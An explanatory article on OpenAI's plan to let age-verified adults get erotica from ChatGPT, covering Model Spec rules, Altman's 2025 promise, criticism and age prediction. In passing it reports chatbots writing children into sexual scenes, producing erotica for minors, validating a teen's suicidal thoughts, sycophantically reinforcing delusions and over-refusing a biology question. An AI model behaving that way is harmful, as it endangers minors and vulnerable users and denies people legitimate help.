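# Sam Altman's plan for erotica in ChatGPT and the "Naughty chats" code

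## ChatGPT's rules on sexual content before the promise, 2021 to August 2025

Adult mode is the usual name for a planned option in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that would let adults have sexual conversations with it. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that ChatGPT would allow erotica (writing meant to arouse) for age-verified adults from December. The promise drew heavy criticism, and Altman was defending it within two days, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*. The feature did not launch in December. In February 2026, the text of an unreleased setting labelled "Naughty chats" was found in version 1.2026.055 of ChatGPT's Android app, and a month later OpenAI halted the project indefinitely.

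OpenAI began arguing with a customer over sexual content in 2021 and later addressed the subject in successive versions of a public rulebook.

### The Model Spec and who can change it

That rulebook is the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave. It covers ChatGPT and the API, the paid service that lets outside developers build OpenAI's models into their own products. OpenAI published the first draft on 8 May 2024 as a guide for the researchers and trainers whose feedback shapes a model's answers, according to its *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). Models do not always follow the Spec, for reasons that include training that lags behind a revision or teaches a model something nobody intended, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI's products also have monitoring and other controls that the Spec does not cover, because it applies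 only to the model.

The version dated 27 October, two weeks after Altman's promise, contains the rules OpenAI was proposing to relax. In it, OpenAI (2025) sorts the content a model should withhold into three classes.

| Class | What falls in it | When the model may produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors, and nothing else | Never, not even when translating or summarising a user's own text |
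| Restricted | For example, detailed weapon-making instructions or sensitive personal data | Only when transforming text that the user has supplied |
| Sensitive | For example, erotica and gore | In fitting contexts, such as education, medicine or history, or when transforming text that the user has supplied |

The model should not produce erotica, gore, or depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other suitable contexts. This rule applies to text, sound and images.

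OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who asks for a "steamy story about two people having sex in a train". In the compliant reply, the model explains that it can't create sexually explicit content, offers something non-graphic instead, and starts a story about the sexual tension between two characters, Amira and Ryu. The violating reply opens with the same sentence about Amira and Ryu but continues into explicit detail. Desire and a sexual plot are therefore acceptable, but graphic description is not. In another example, a user asks what happens physically during intercourse, and the model violates the rules by being too cautious, refusing because it mistakes a biology question for a request for erotica.

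Every rule in the Spec has a level of authority, which determines whose instruction takes priority when two conflict. The levels, from highest to lowest, are Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. The erotica rule is at the System level, while the ban on sexual content involving minors is at the Root level.

A Root rule comes only from the Spec and the detailed policies within it. Users and developers cannot override it, and OpenAI can change it only by rewriting the rule for everyone, not by sending the model a message during a conversation. Users and developers cannot override a System rule either, so a user cannot get the explicit version by saying they are forty years old. But OpenAI can override a System rule with a system message, a block of instructions that it inserts into a conversation, often without the user seeing it. OpenAI says it has this level because some rules may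 need to vary with the product in which the model runs or with characteristics of the user, such as age.

An adult setting could work the same way. Once a user had proved their age and turned the setting on, OpenAI's software would add a system message to their conversations. That message would override the erotica rule, so the explicit continuation of the train story would no longer be a violation. It would not override the ban on sexual content involving minors, which outranks the message. If a verified adult asked for a sexual story about a high-school student, ChatGPT would still refuse, whether or not it was presented as fiction.

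This arrangement fits badly with one of the document's "red-line principles", in which OpenAI commits never to let customisation or personalisation in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, override anything above the Guideline level. Taken literally, that seems to rule out a ChatGPT setting that suspends a System rule. The text leaves OpenAI free to argue that the company does the overriding and the user only qualifies for it, or to rewrite the erotica rule so that it no longer applies to verified adults.

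OpenAI introduced the Root and System labels only on 12 September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Before then, the top level was called Platform, and Platform rules had the same authority as OpenAI's system messages, so it was unclear whether a system message could have unlocked erotica. In the February version, OpenAI (2025) let a later instruction supersede an earlier one of equal rank, but also told the model to default to inaction when two Platform principles clashed. Splitting Platform into Root and System in September removed this ambiguity.

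There is little evidence that this change was groundwork for adult mode. OpenAI explained the September revision mainly by the arrival of models that take actions on a user's behalf, and a level that varies with age could equally serve a stricter version for teenagers or a looser one for adults.

### The text game of 2021

OpenAI's first serious trouble with erotica came through a customer. In December 2019, Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched AI Dungeon, an online adventure game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. The game first ran on a model that OpenAI had released openly, then moved in July 2020 to GPT-3, its stronger commercial successor. OpenAI required most GPT-3 customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but did not require Latitude to, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game.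 It Got Much Darker* (2021).

From the beginning, some players liked how fluently the game wrote about sex. Others got sex without asking for it, for instance when they tried to mount a dragon and the story turned sexual. Players also noticed in the early months that the model sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. In April 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI showed that some players were typing prompts that produced stories of sexual encounters involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. "This is not the future for AI that any of us want," Altman said in a statement.

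A security flaw had left every story in the game open to the public, and one player downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April. He analysed 188,000 of them and found words suggesting explicit sex in 31 percent, which became the best-known figure from the affair. A word search cannot distinguish a love scene between adults from something abusive, and because the figure counts adventures rather than players, a few very active players could account for much of the total. Even so, erotica was plainly not a fringe use of the game.

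Players complained that Latitude's hurried filter flagged phrases like "8-year-old laptop", and those who wrote sexual fiction about adults objected that staff might read their private stories. Latitude promised to keep supporting consensual adult content, which OpenAI's own filters would have blocked. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* describes a choice between building a filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which barred both sex and ordinary fantasy violence. An OpenAI spokesperson, however, told Wired that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology.

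OpenAI then debated the issue for months and prohibited erotic uses of its models altogether, according to Steven Adler, who led its product safety team at the time. The main source for this is his October 2025 essay in the New York Times, which also appeared in DT Next as *Moral hazard*.

Sexual content involving children had set off the crisis in 2021, but Adler attributes the general ban to users' intense emotional attachments to chatbots and to the danger that volatile sexual exchanges posed for people already struggling with their mental health. He says the company decided to wait because it had no tools to manage such use safely, not because erotica itself was the problem.

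Adler was writing four years later as a critic of the October promise, which may have influenced what he emphasized, but he did take part in the decision. If he remembers correctly, an age check could have addressed only half of the original concern. The other half was emotional dependence, meaning reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company to a degree that harms the user, which can affect adults too.

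### "Age-appropriate contexts" and "grown-up mode" in 2024

The first Model Spec, in May 2024, had a single broad rule against NSFW ("not safe for work") content. It covered anything inappropriate for a conversation in a professional setting, and OpenAI's examples were erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. In a comment directly beneath the rule (reproduced in Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*), OpenAI said it was exploring whether it could responsibly let people generate NSFW content "in age-appropriate contexts", both in ChatGPT and through the API.

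This comment committed the company to very little, since it said only "whether" and gave no date or method for establishing anyone's age. It still attracted attention, much of it under headlines about porn, and OpenAI denied that it had pornography in mind. Joanne Jang, who worked on the Spec, told the American broadcaster NPR that the company was not trying to make AI porn, though she said the answer depended on the definition of the word. Deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people, were out of the question.

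The denial is hard to assess because it relied on a distinction between erotica and pornography that OpenAI never drew. A written love scene is easy to tell from a pornographic video, but the rule listed erotica by name, and the comment beneath it concerned NSFW content as a whole. The comment was not limited to text and gave no test for telling acceptable erotica from pornography.

In December 2024 Altman publicly agreed with the idea of a "grown-up mode", according to TechYes's copy of a report by the technology site The Verge. The phrase might have meant allowing sex, gore or swearing, which one rule had grouped together, or simply fewer refusals. OpenAI made the idea more specific two months later.

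### The February 2025 revision and its headlines

On 12 February 2025 OpenAI replaced the Spec with a much longer one, which ran to 63 pages according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. The announcement, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), emphasized intellectual freedom, the principle that people should be able to explore and debate any subject with an AI as long as it does no significant harm. The announcement did not mention erotica.

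Still, the narrower rule against erotica, illegal or non-consensual sex and extreme gore had replaced the broad NSFW rule. Swearing became a matter of style, which a user could unlock just by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. Slurs fell under a separate rule on hateful content. The erotica rule also gained exceptions for scientific, historical, news, "creative" and other suitable contexts.

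The comment beneath the rule also changed. OpenAI wrote that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode", and that it was now exploring how to let them generate erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts. In May 2024 it had been exploring whether it could. The new comment ruled out sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. The move from "whether" to "how" is the closest the February text comes to a change of policy on erotica for adults, though it was still only a statement of intent.

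Some coverage went much further. Slashdot's *OpenAI Eases Content Restrictions For ChatGPT With New 'Grown-Up Mode'* relayed a report from the technology site Ars Technica that OpenAI was allowing erotica and gore without warnings in "appropriate contexts".

Slashdot's headline was wrong about the grown-up mode, which did not exist. The comment described it only as something under study. The Decoder's headline accurately said that OpenAI was *thinking about* one. Slashdot was right that OpenAI had eased its restrictions, since the old rule had no comparable list of exceptions, but ChatGPT still wasn't allowed to write erotica for adults. In the train story example, which was already in the February version, a flat refusal and a non-explicit story both complied with the rule, while an explicit story violated it. The rule stood at Platform, the highest level at the time, so no user or developer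 could override it.

The word "creative" gives the other reading some support. A short story is clearly creative writing, yet OpenAI used one as its example of what the rule forbids. OpenAI did not define "creative context", but the exception and the example are consistent only if the term means something narrower than fiction. It might cover an explicit passage in a novel with other purposes, but not a scene written solely to arouse.

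Readers immediately disagreed about this. In a discussion on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, one contributor noted that the explicit continuation counted as a violation even though the user clearly wanted it. Another said the exception for art covered practically any erotica, but admitted that users had to persuade the model first. That admission weakens the claim, because users would not need to persuade the model if the rule really allowed explicit erotica.

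In the thread *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?* on OpenAI's own forum, some users saw only an old initiative and nothing new. Another said their ChatGPT now produced fully NSFW material with no warnings. That may well be true, but it is poor evidence of what the rule allowed. OpenAI stated at the start of the February document that its models did not yet fully reflect it, so an explicit story might just as easily have been a mistake by the model as something the rule permitted.

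Later versions support the stricter reading, since all of them still treated the explicit story as a violation. The 11 April version (OpenAI, 2025) kept the rule, the train example and the Platform label unchanged. By late October the company had changed "creative" to "artistic" and dropped the flat refusal from the example in favour of the reply that declines the explicit version and offers a tamer one. The second change matches a general shift in how OpenAI wanted its models to refuse, which it recorded in September as "safe completion".

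The comment about exploring a grown-up mode also stayed in the October version, word for word, although Altman had by then named December as the launch month. In its account of its approach, OpenAI says it usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead. A December launch was within that period, but the published rule did not allow for it.

### The "sex bot avatar" remark

In August 2025 Altman was still presenting restraint on sexual content as a point in OpenAI's favour. In an interview, the video journalist Cleo Abram asked him for a decision that had been good for the world but not for winning. He said he was proud of how rarely the company pursued things that would bring faster growth or more time spent in ChatGPT. When she pressed him for an example, he said OpenAI had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT.

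An avatar of that sort is a character with a face and a personality, designed to flirt and keep a user company. The erotica rule covers what the model will write when a user asks, so a company can consistently decline to build such avatars while permitting erotica. But Altman's reason for being proud is hard to limit to avatars. If the objection is to features that win users' time at the expense of their interests, it applies to any sexual use of a chatbot that people find difficult to leave. By Adler's account, a similar worry led OpenAI to ban erotica in 2021.

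## Altman's promise of erotica for verified adults, September and October 2025

A month after he told Abram he was proud of keeping a "sex bot avatar" out of ChatGPT, Altman published the principles on which he would base his October promise. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, a post on OpenAI's website dated 16 September, Altman (2025) named three of them and admitted that they conflict.

Altman wants the law to protect conversations with AI as it protects what a patient tells a doctor. He allows exceptions for threats to someone's life and other grave risks, which OpenAI may pass to human reviewers.

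Altman wrote that adults should be able to use OpenAI's tools as they like within very broad limits of safety. ChatGPT would not flirt much by default, but "if an adult user asks for it, they should get it". As a harder example, he wrote that ChatGPT should not by default explain how to commit suicide, but should help an adult write a story in which a character does. People at OpenAI referred to this approach internally as "Treat our adult users like adults". He wrote that this freedom should not extend to causing harm or undermining someone else's freedom.

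OpenAI's policy for teenagers put safety ahead of privacy and freedom. ChatGPT would not flirt with them, even if asked, or discuss suicide or self-harm with them, even in creative writing. OpenAI was building age-prediction software to estimate whether users were under 18 from how they used ChatGPT. If in doubt, it would treat them as minors. In some cases or countries, it might ask for an identity document.

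Giving adults more freedom therefore depends on sorting users by age, which reduces adults' privacy somewhat. Altman called this tradeoff worthwhile. He did not mention erotica. Flirting is much milder than erotica, and the Model Spec already let ChatGPT write about sexual tension. But he set the same terms for flirting as he later did for erotica: little by default, more on request, and only for adults.

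### The GPT-4o protest and the suicide lawsuits

Altman had already used the phrase about adults in public on 11 August, while users were protesting over the loss of the model GPT-4o. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, until then the default for most users, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August. The software developer Simon Willison recorded in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that there was no transition period.

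Some users complained that their work routines had been broken, while others felt they had lost someone. One user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted by the newsletter Platformer in *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Almost six thousand people signed a petition to keep the model (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). Altman relented within a day, and by 12 August all paying users could choose GPT-4o again.

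*Sam Altman is 'uneasy' about the way people use ChatGPT*, from the technology site TechRadar, covers Altman's post of 11 August. He wrote that most users could keep fiction and reality apart but a small percentage could not. Treating adults like adults would therefore, he said, sometimes include "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want". This version of the principle was more protective than the one he published in September. A few days after the August post, he told reporters over dinner that very few people had intense relationships with a model, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*.

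When OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, the model's defenders again begged Altman to keep it, Fortune (2026) reported. Altman said at the time that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept".

Meanwhile, bereaved parents were suing over what chatbots had said to their children. On 26 August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, and Altman personally, in a San Francisco court over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had killed himself in April. The Raines allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), the Tech Justice Law Project press release announcing the suit. The suit was the first to accuse OpenAI of wrongful death.

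Unlike the Raine case, an earlier lawsuit is partly about sex. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She told the US Senate that chatbots had "sexually groomed" him, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI's new plan to allow adults-only erotica*.

On 22 October, eight days after Altman promised erotica, the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its self-harm safeguards by revising the Model Spec two months before Adam died, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). The timing suggests they meant the February 2025 revision, which also narrowed the rule on sexual content. The family's lawyers said the amendment changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional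 misconduct, which could raise the damages, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported for TIME. No court had ruled on the family's allegations when Altman announced that OpenAI could safely relax its restrictions.

### The hint about "mature" apps

The first public sign that the September principles might extend to adult content came in early October at OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company announced that outside developers could build apps that run inside ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Goes All-In on Vibe Coding* reported that, under the company's guidelines, these apps had to suit users as young as 13, but support for "mature (18+) experiences" would come "once appropriate age verification and controls are in place".

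OpenAI was describing other companies' apps, not ChatGPT's own replies, and it did not define "mature" or give a date. In mid-2026 its developer guidelines still contained the same sentence, in the future tense.

Some coverage overstated what OpenAI's Model Spec allowed. Futurism's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on OpenAI's Foray Into Smut* quoted a line saying that only sexual content involving minors counts as prohibited, and took this to suggest that developers had wide latitude. But "prohibited" is only the strictest of the Model Spec's classes, and erotica was restricted under a different one.

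### What Altman claimed on 14 October

Altman made the promise in a short post on X on Tuesday 14 October. Most of the later argument was about whether the post's claims were true and how they fitted together.

Altman began by saying that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive to make sure we were being careful with mental health issues", and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025) quoted the passage.

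That explains some of ChatGPT's restrictions but not the published rule against erotica, which was in the first Model Spec more than a year earlier. Three days later, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*), Altman said he had meant a decision made over the summer, particularly to protect teenagers. One problem was that ChatGPT would encourage delusions when people had it role-play or pretend to write a book. Lifting those limits would give adults back what they had before, but allowing erotica would permit more than the published rules ever had.

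Altman then claimed that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had "new tools", so it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". The rest of the post depends on this claim, but he gave no evidence for it and did not name the tools. He may have meant the parental controls OpenAI had announced in September and the measures it listed later in October: wider access to crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks, and the transfer of sensitive conversations to safer models.

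The first of two planned changes, due within weeks, was a version of ChatGPT with a personality that "behaves more like what people liked about 4o", as quoted in Malwarebytes' *NSFW ChatGPT?* (2025). It would be able to write in a very human-like way or act like a friend, "but only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing" (trying to maximise the time people spend in the app). Altman attached no age condition to this change.

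The other change was erotica. Altman wrote that in December, "as we roll out age-gating more fully" and as part of the principle about adults, "we will allow even more, like erotica for verified adults". BBC's *ChatGPT will soon allow erotica for verified adults, says OpenAI boss* quotes the full sentence. "Verified" suggests that users would have to prove their age, whereas the plan in the September post relied mainly on software that estimates it. Altman did not say whether an estimate would be enough.

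He did not define erotica either. Gizmodo asked OpenAI whether the word covered only chats or also images, and had not received an answer when it published *Sam Altman Would Like Us All to Be Grown-Ups*. The difference matters legally in Britain, where, the BBC noted, the Online Safety Act requires age checks for pornographic images, including AI-generated ones, but not for written erotica.

### How he defended it

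Altman first clarified the plan in replies to other users on X. He said of erotica that users "won't get it unless you ask for it", PinkNews reported. PinkNews took this to mean some kind of opt-in, but it could equally mean that ChatGPT would write a sex scene when a verified adult requested one.

In another reply, Altman wrote that even a tiny share of fragile users matters at ChatGPT's size, since "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". He said OpenAI had to learn to protect them, and that adults who were not at risk of serious harm should then have a great deal of freedom. MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT* reported the exchange.

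On the afternoon of Wednesday 15 October, Altman posted a longer defence. He wrote that he had not expected erotica to dominate the reaction, as it was "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults". He said OpenAI would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, still forbid things that harm others, and treat users in a mental-health crisis very differently from other users. But he added that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and wanted to draw boundaries as society does with R-rated films.

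He also wrote that "we are not loosening any policies related to mental health". That is hard to reconcile with his post from the day before, in which he described the restrictions as mental-health precautions and said OpenAI would relax them. The two statements are consistent only if OpenAI planned to keep its rules for people in crisis while lifting limits it had imposed on everyone. OpenAI would then have to know which users were in crisis, and The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* pointed out that Altman did not explain how it would.

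By 17 October Altman was treating the uproar as a sign that he had misjudged his audience. He told Cowen that he had "dashed this tweet off", closed his computer and expected no controversy. He suggested that people may not believe in freedom of expression as much as they claim. He also qualified his principle of treating adults like adults, saying that it applied to "adults of sound mind" because society already treats people in a psychiatric crisis differently.

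The caveat means OpenAI has to establish more than a user's age before it unlocks anything, because an age check can't show whether the user is well.

### The case for letting adults have it

Altman's argument was about autonomy. Adults may read erotic novels and watch films that children may not, so a company that can tell adults from children has little reason to hold adults to a child's limits. Cowen agreed and described the policy as OpenAI merely declining to stop people.

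The comparison with films supports an age limit, but it does less to address the worry about attachment that Adler described. A film is the same for every viewer and ends after two hours, while a chatbot adapts to its user and continues for as long as they do. An adult may still be entitled to choose that, but the choice is more like starting a relationship than watching a film, and the rating system is little help in predicting whether it will go well.

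Fiction writers had a more practical complaint, that ChatGPT refused creative work that OpenAI's written rules allowed. Users on OpenAI's forum had been campaigning for an age-verified adult mode in a thread called *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. The Model Spec partly supports their complaint, since it makes an exception for artistic contexts and counts needless refusals as errors.

OpenAI could address much of that complaint by training its models to follow the existing rule. Writers whose explicit scenes are mainly meant to arouse would still need a new rule. Knowing a user's age would help both groups, because a model that may be talking to a 14-year-old has good reason to be cautious with an ambiguous request.

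The thread's members greeted Altman's post with delight and some impatience. One predicted that in December OpenAI would postpone the feature to late in the first quarter.

Many people who wanted looser limits were not asking for sex. One user on X asked Altman why age checks "always have to lead to erotica", saying they only wanted ChatGPT to stop treating them like a toddler. Another said ChatGPT had become "a compliance bot" and that they would welcome a livelier one that kept its safeguards. These replies support Altman's claim that erotica was only one example, and suggest that OpenAI could have met much of the demand without it.

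### Parents, profits and the doubts about motive

The investor Mark Cuban became the best-known critic. "This is going to backfire. Hard," he replied to Altman. He argued that no parent would trust the age check to stop their children, and that parents would steer them to competing chatbots.

OpenAI told Nolan that ChatGPT would use the stricter version for minors whenever it could not confidently confirm a user's age, and that adults could then prove theirs. This approach reduces the risk of mistaking a child for an adult, but it misclassifies some adults as minors. It does not fully answer Cuban's prediction about what parents would believe, because a check could work well and still fail to persuade them.

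OpenAI's record gave parents some reason for doubt. In April 2025, the technology site TechCrunch reported that ChatGPT would write graphic erotica for accounts whose owners had registered as minors, and OpenAI said it was rolling out a fix. The BBC mentioned this in its report on Altman's promise. OpenAI already had those users' stated ages, so a better age check would not have helped. An adult mode would also need ChatGPT to withhold erotica from accounts identified as belonging to minors.

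Cuban's deeper objection was that he feared children would develop relationships with a chatbot without their parents' knowledge. "This is not about porn," he wrote. He also doubted that it was safe for young adults, since nobody yet knew how addictive these systems could be, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. If that is the danger, the friendlier personality that Altman promised within weeks deserved at least as much scrutiny as the erotica, because a child can become attached to a chatbot that never mentions sex.

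Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also classed erotic content as "emotional engagement with the models" in comments to Nolan. Altman had treated erotica as content that should be age-restricted, like an R-rated film. In Ji's view, it is part of a relationship, and an age limit does not reduce the risks to adults.

Though critical of the plan, Ji thought OpenAI was in a difficult position because its users plainly wanted such relationships. She read the very public announcement as a signal to them that OpenAI had heard their demands. Altman mentioned 4o by name in the post, which supports her reading. She also suggested that OpenAI wanted to keep its existing customers while testing whether it could win others from specialised companion apps such as Replika.

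An expert on dating chatbots told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's subscriptions were not earning much and that erotica would bring "quick money" (O'Brien, 2025, *Dating chatbot expert*). Roytburg reported that Deutsche Bank analysts had found European spending on ChatGPT had stalled.

Altman came closest to a reply with his remark about not "usage-maxxing", but that remark was about the new personality, not erotica. He had already conceded in August, in his remark about the sex bot avatar, that sexual features can be good for business. This doesn't establish why OpenAI chose to offer erotica, but it makes the company's judgment that the feature was safe less persuasive without outside evidence.

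The timing also angered politicians. On 13 October California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, a bill to restrict companion chatbots for children, saying that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely. Altman made his announcement less than 24 hours later. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who supported the bill, said in her office's *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025) that AI companies "will always choose profits over children's lives".

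OpenAI could consistently oppose the bill, which was about minors, and promise erotica to adults. The criticism depends on the age check failing. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) noted that U.S. Senator Josh Hawley was already circulating a draft ban on AI companions for minors. The Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry into chatbots and children.

### Had OpenAI solved the mental-health problems?

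OpenAI's claim to have mitigated these problems immediately drew scepticism. In *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*, the technology site 404 Media pointed to the distress of users who lost their preferred models in August. One had written that GPT-4.5, another of the withdrawn models, was their only friend. This distress was good evidence that some adults depended heavily on ChatGPT, but it could not show how well OpenAI's later changes had worked.

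OpenAI published its evidence on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It had worked with more than 170 clinicians and compared an updated GPT-5 with the 15 August version. In the table below, a poor response is one that falls short of OpenAI's guidelines.

| Problem | Users showing possible signs in a given week | Estimated fall in poor responses in real use | Good responses in difficult tests, before and after |
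|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | About 80% | 50% → 97% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent was about 1.2 million people, close to the million Altman mentioned in his reply on X. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its estimates could change significantly.

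If the figures are right, the October model handled these conversations much better than the August one. Clinicians also found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from it than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. But OpenAI measured ChatGPT's answers, not their effects on users, and none of the results were for sexual conversations.

This work was also somewhat at odds with the rest of Altman's plan. OpenAI had trained the model to encourage users who preferred it to people to seek human company, while Altman was promising a ChatGPT that would act like a friend on request and, later, write erotica. A model might be able to do all three, but the tests did not show this.

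In the essay that DT Next republished, Adler also objected that OpenAI had disclosed how many users showed signs of distress but had given no earlier figures, so outsiders could not tell whether the number had fallen. He wanted regular public reports, perhaps every quarter. He also recalled that in spring 2025 OpenAI had released and then withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions. The company later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, although such a test costs less than ten dollars of computing. Given that episode, his demand that OpenAI prove its claim before allowing erotica seems reasonable. OpenAI took a first step by publishing the October figures, but did so only after Altman had promised to allow erotica.

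On the day it published them, OpenAI issued the new version of the Model Spec, which kept the rule against erotica and made explicit that models should support users' relationships with other people.

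## How ChatGPT was to tell adults from minors, September 2025 to February 2026

When Altman promised erotica to "verified adults" in October 2025, ChatGPT mostly relied on users to state their own age. OpenAI planned to add the age-prediction software that Altman had described in September, as well as age verification, in which users prove their age with, for example, a selfie or an identity document. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, described the plan as a possible hybrid of the two and noted that OpenAI had not said how the prediction would work or when it would begin.

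Age prediction requires no action from users, so OpenAI can run it on everyone. Age verification is harder to fool but more intrusive, and in OpenAI's design most adults would have to verify their age only if the software had mistaken them for minors.

### From announcement to release

OpenAI announced age prediction on 16 September 2025, the same day as Altman's post on teenagers, freedom and privacy. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), the company called it a long-term project and warned that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age". It said parental controls would be the most reliable protection for families until age prediction was ready. These controls work only if a parent sets them up. The parent can link their account to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, set hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if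 the system detects acute distress.

Altman had said erotica would arrive in December, but on 11 December Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, postponed the launch. She told reporters at a GPT-5.2 briefing that adult mode would arrive in the first quarter of 2026 because the company wanted to get better at age prediction first, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*. OpenAI was then testing its age-prediction software in some countries to see how well it identified teenagers and how often it mistook adults for them.

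OpenAI released age prediction widely on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow within weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) linked the release directly to the coming adult content. OpenAI did not mention erotica in its own announcement, but said age prediction would help it "treat adults like adults". The release left about ten weeks until the end of the quarter Simo had named.

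### How the check works

ChatGPT first relies on the age a user gives when signing up. Anyone who gives an age under 18 gets the under-18 experience, the stricter version of ChatGPT for users known or thought to be minors. For everyone else, a model predicts whether the account belongs to a minor. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the prediction is based on how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* later added the general topics the user talks about.

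None of these signals reveals an age directly. The system might classify a 34-year-old tutor as a minor if she opened her account last month and uses it mainly on weekday afternoons to prepare algebra exercises. It might classify a 16-year-old boy as an adult if he writes code late at night on a three-year-old account. OpenAI has not explained how much weight each signal carries, so outsiders can't tell how the system would classify either person.

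The software moves an account into the under-18 experience if it estimates that the owner is probably a minor. It does the same if its estimate is uncertain or it has too little information to make one. This default is the main protection in the design, but its strength depends on how much doubt OpenAI requires to trigger it. A threshold of a 10 percent chance that the user is a minor would catch more teenagers and inconvenience more adults than a threshold of 40 percent. OpenAI sets the threshold and has not published it.

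If the software wrongly classes an adult as a minor, the adult can start a check in the account settings with Persona, an outside identity-verification company. In January OpenAI described the check as a live selfie. As of November 2026, the help page also lists a government-issued ID, and Persona may ask for one or both depending on the country. If the user submits an ID, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photograph with the selfie. Adults who prefer not to verify their age can keep using ChatGPT with the restrictions for teenagers.

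OpenAI may revise its age prediction as an account builds up more history. It can switch a user who has had the adult version for months to the teenage one, with an email inviting them to verify their age. Once a user has verified that they are an adult, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

### What the under-18 experience blocks

OpenAI's January announcement lists the content that the stricter version is meant to reduce:

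- graphic violence and gore
- viral challenges that could encourage risky behaviour
- sexual, romantic or violent role play
- depictions of self-harm
- content promoting extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming

Of the under-18 restrictions, the one on romantic role play goes furthest beyond the ordinary rules, which let ChatGPT write about desire and sexual tension. In the under-18 experience, ChatGPT should not play a 15-year-old's boyfriend, even without sexual content.

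On 18 December 2025 OpenAI added under-18 principles to the Model Spec, covering users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments. The model should put teenagers' safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals, and encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help. It should treat teenagers as teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults, and tell them openly what to expect. OpenAI shared the principles in advance with outside experts, including the American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft.

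As well as blocking content, the principles cover how the model should behave when a conversation turns to risky subjects such as suicide, sexualised role play, drugs, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The model should offer a safer alternative and point the teenager towards someone they trust, or towards emergency services if the danger is imminent. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, later wrote that the principles also forbid ChatGPT to engage romantically, encourage emotional dependence, or claim to be human or sentient (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*).

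OpenAI had given teenagers written protection against the attachments that, according to Adler, worried the company in 2021, but a teenager loses this protection if the software mistakes them for an adult.

Before adult mode existed, a teenager mistaken for an adult would get romantic role play and somewhat looser treatment of violence, but the rule against erotica would still apply, as it did to everyone. With adult mode, the same mistake could also expose the teenager to erotica. This may be why Simo made better age prediction a condition of launching adult mode, even though OpenAI was willing to release the prediction software for general use in January.

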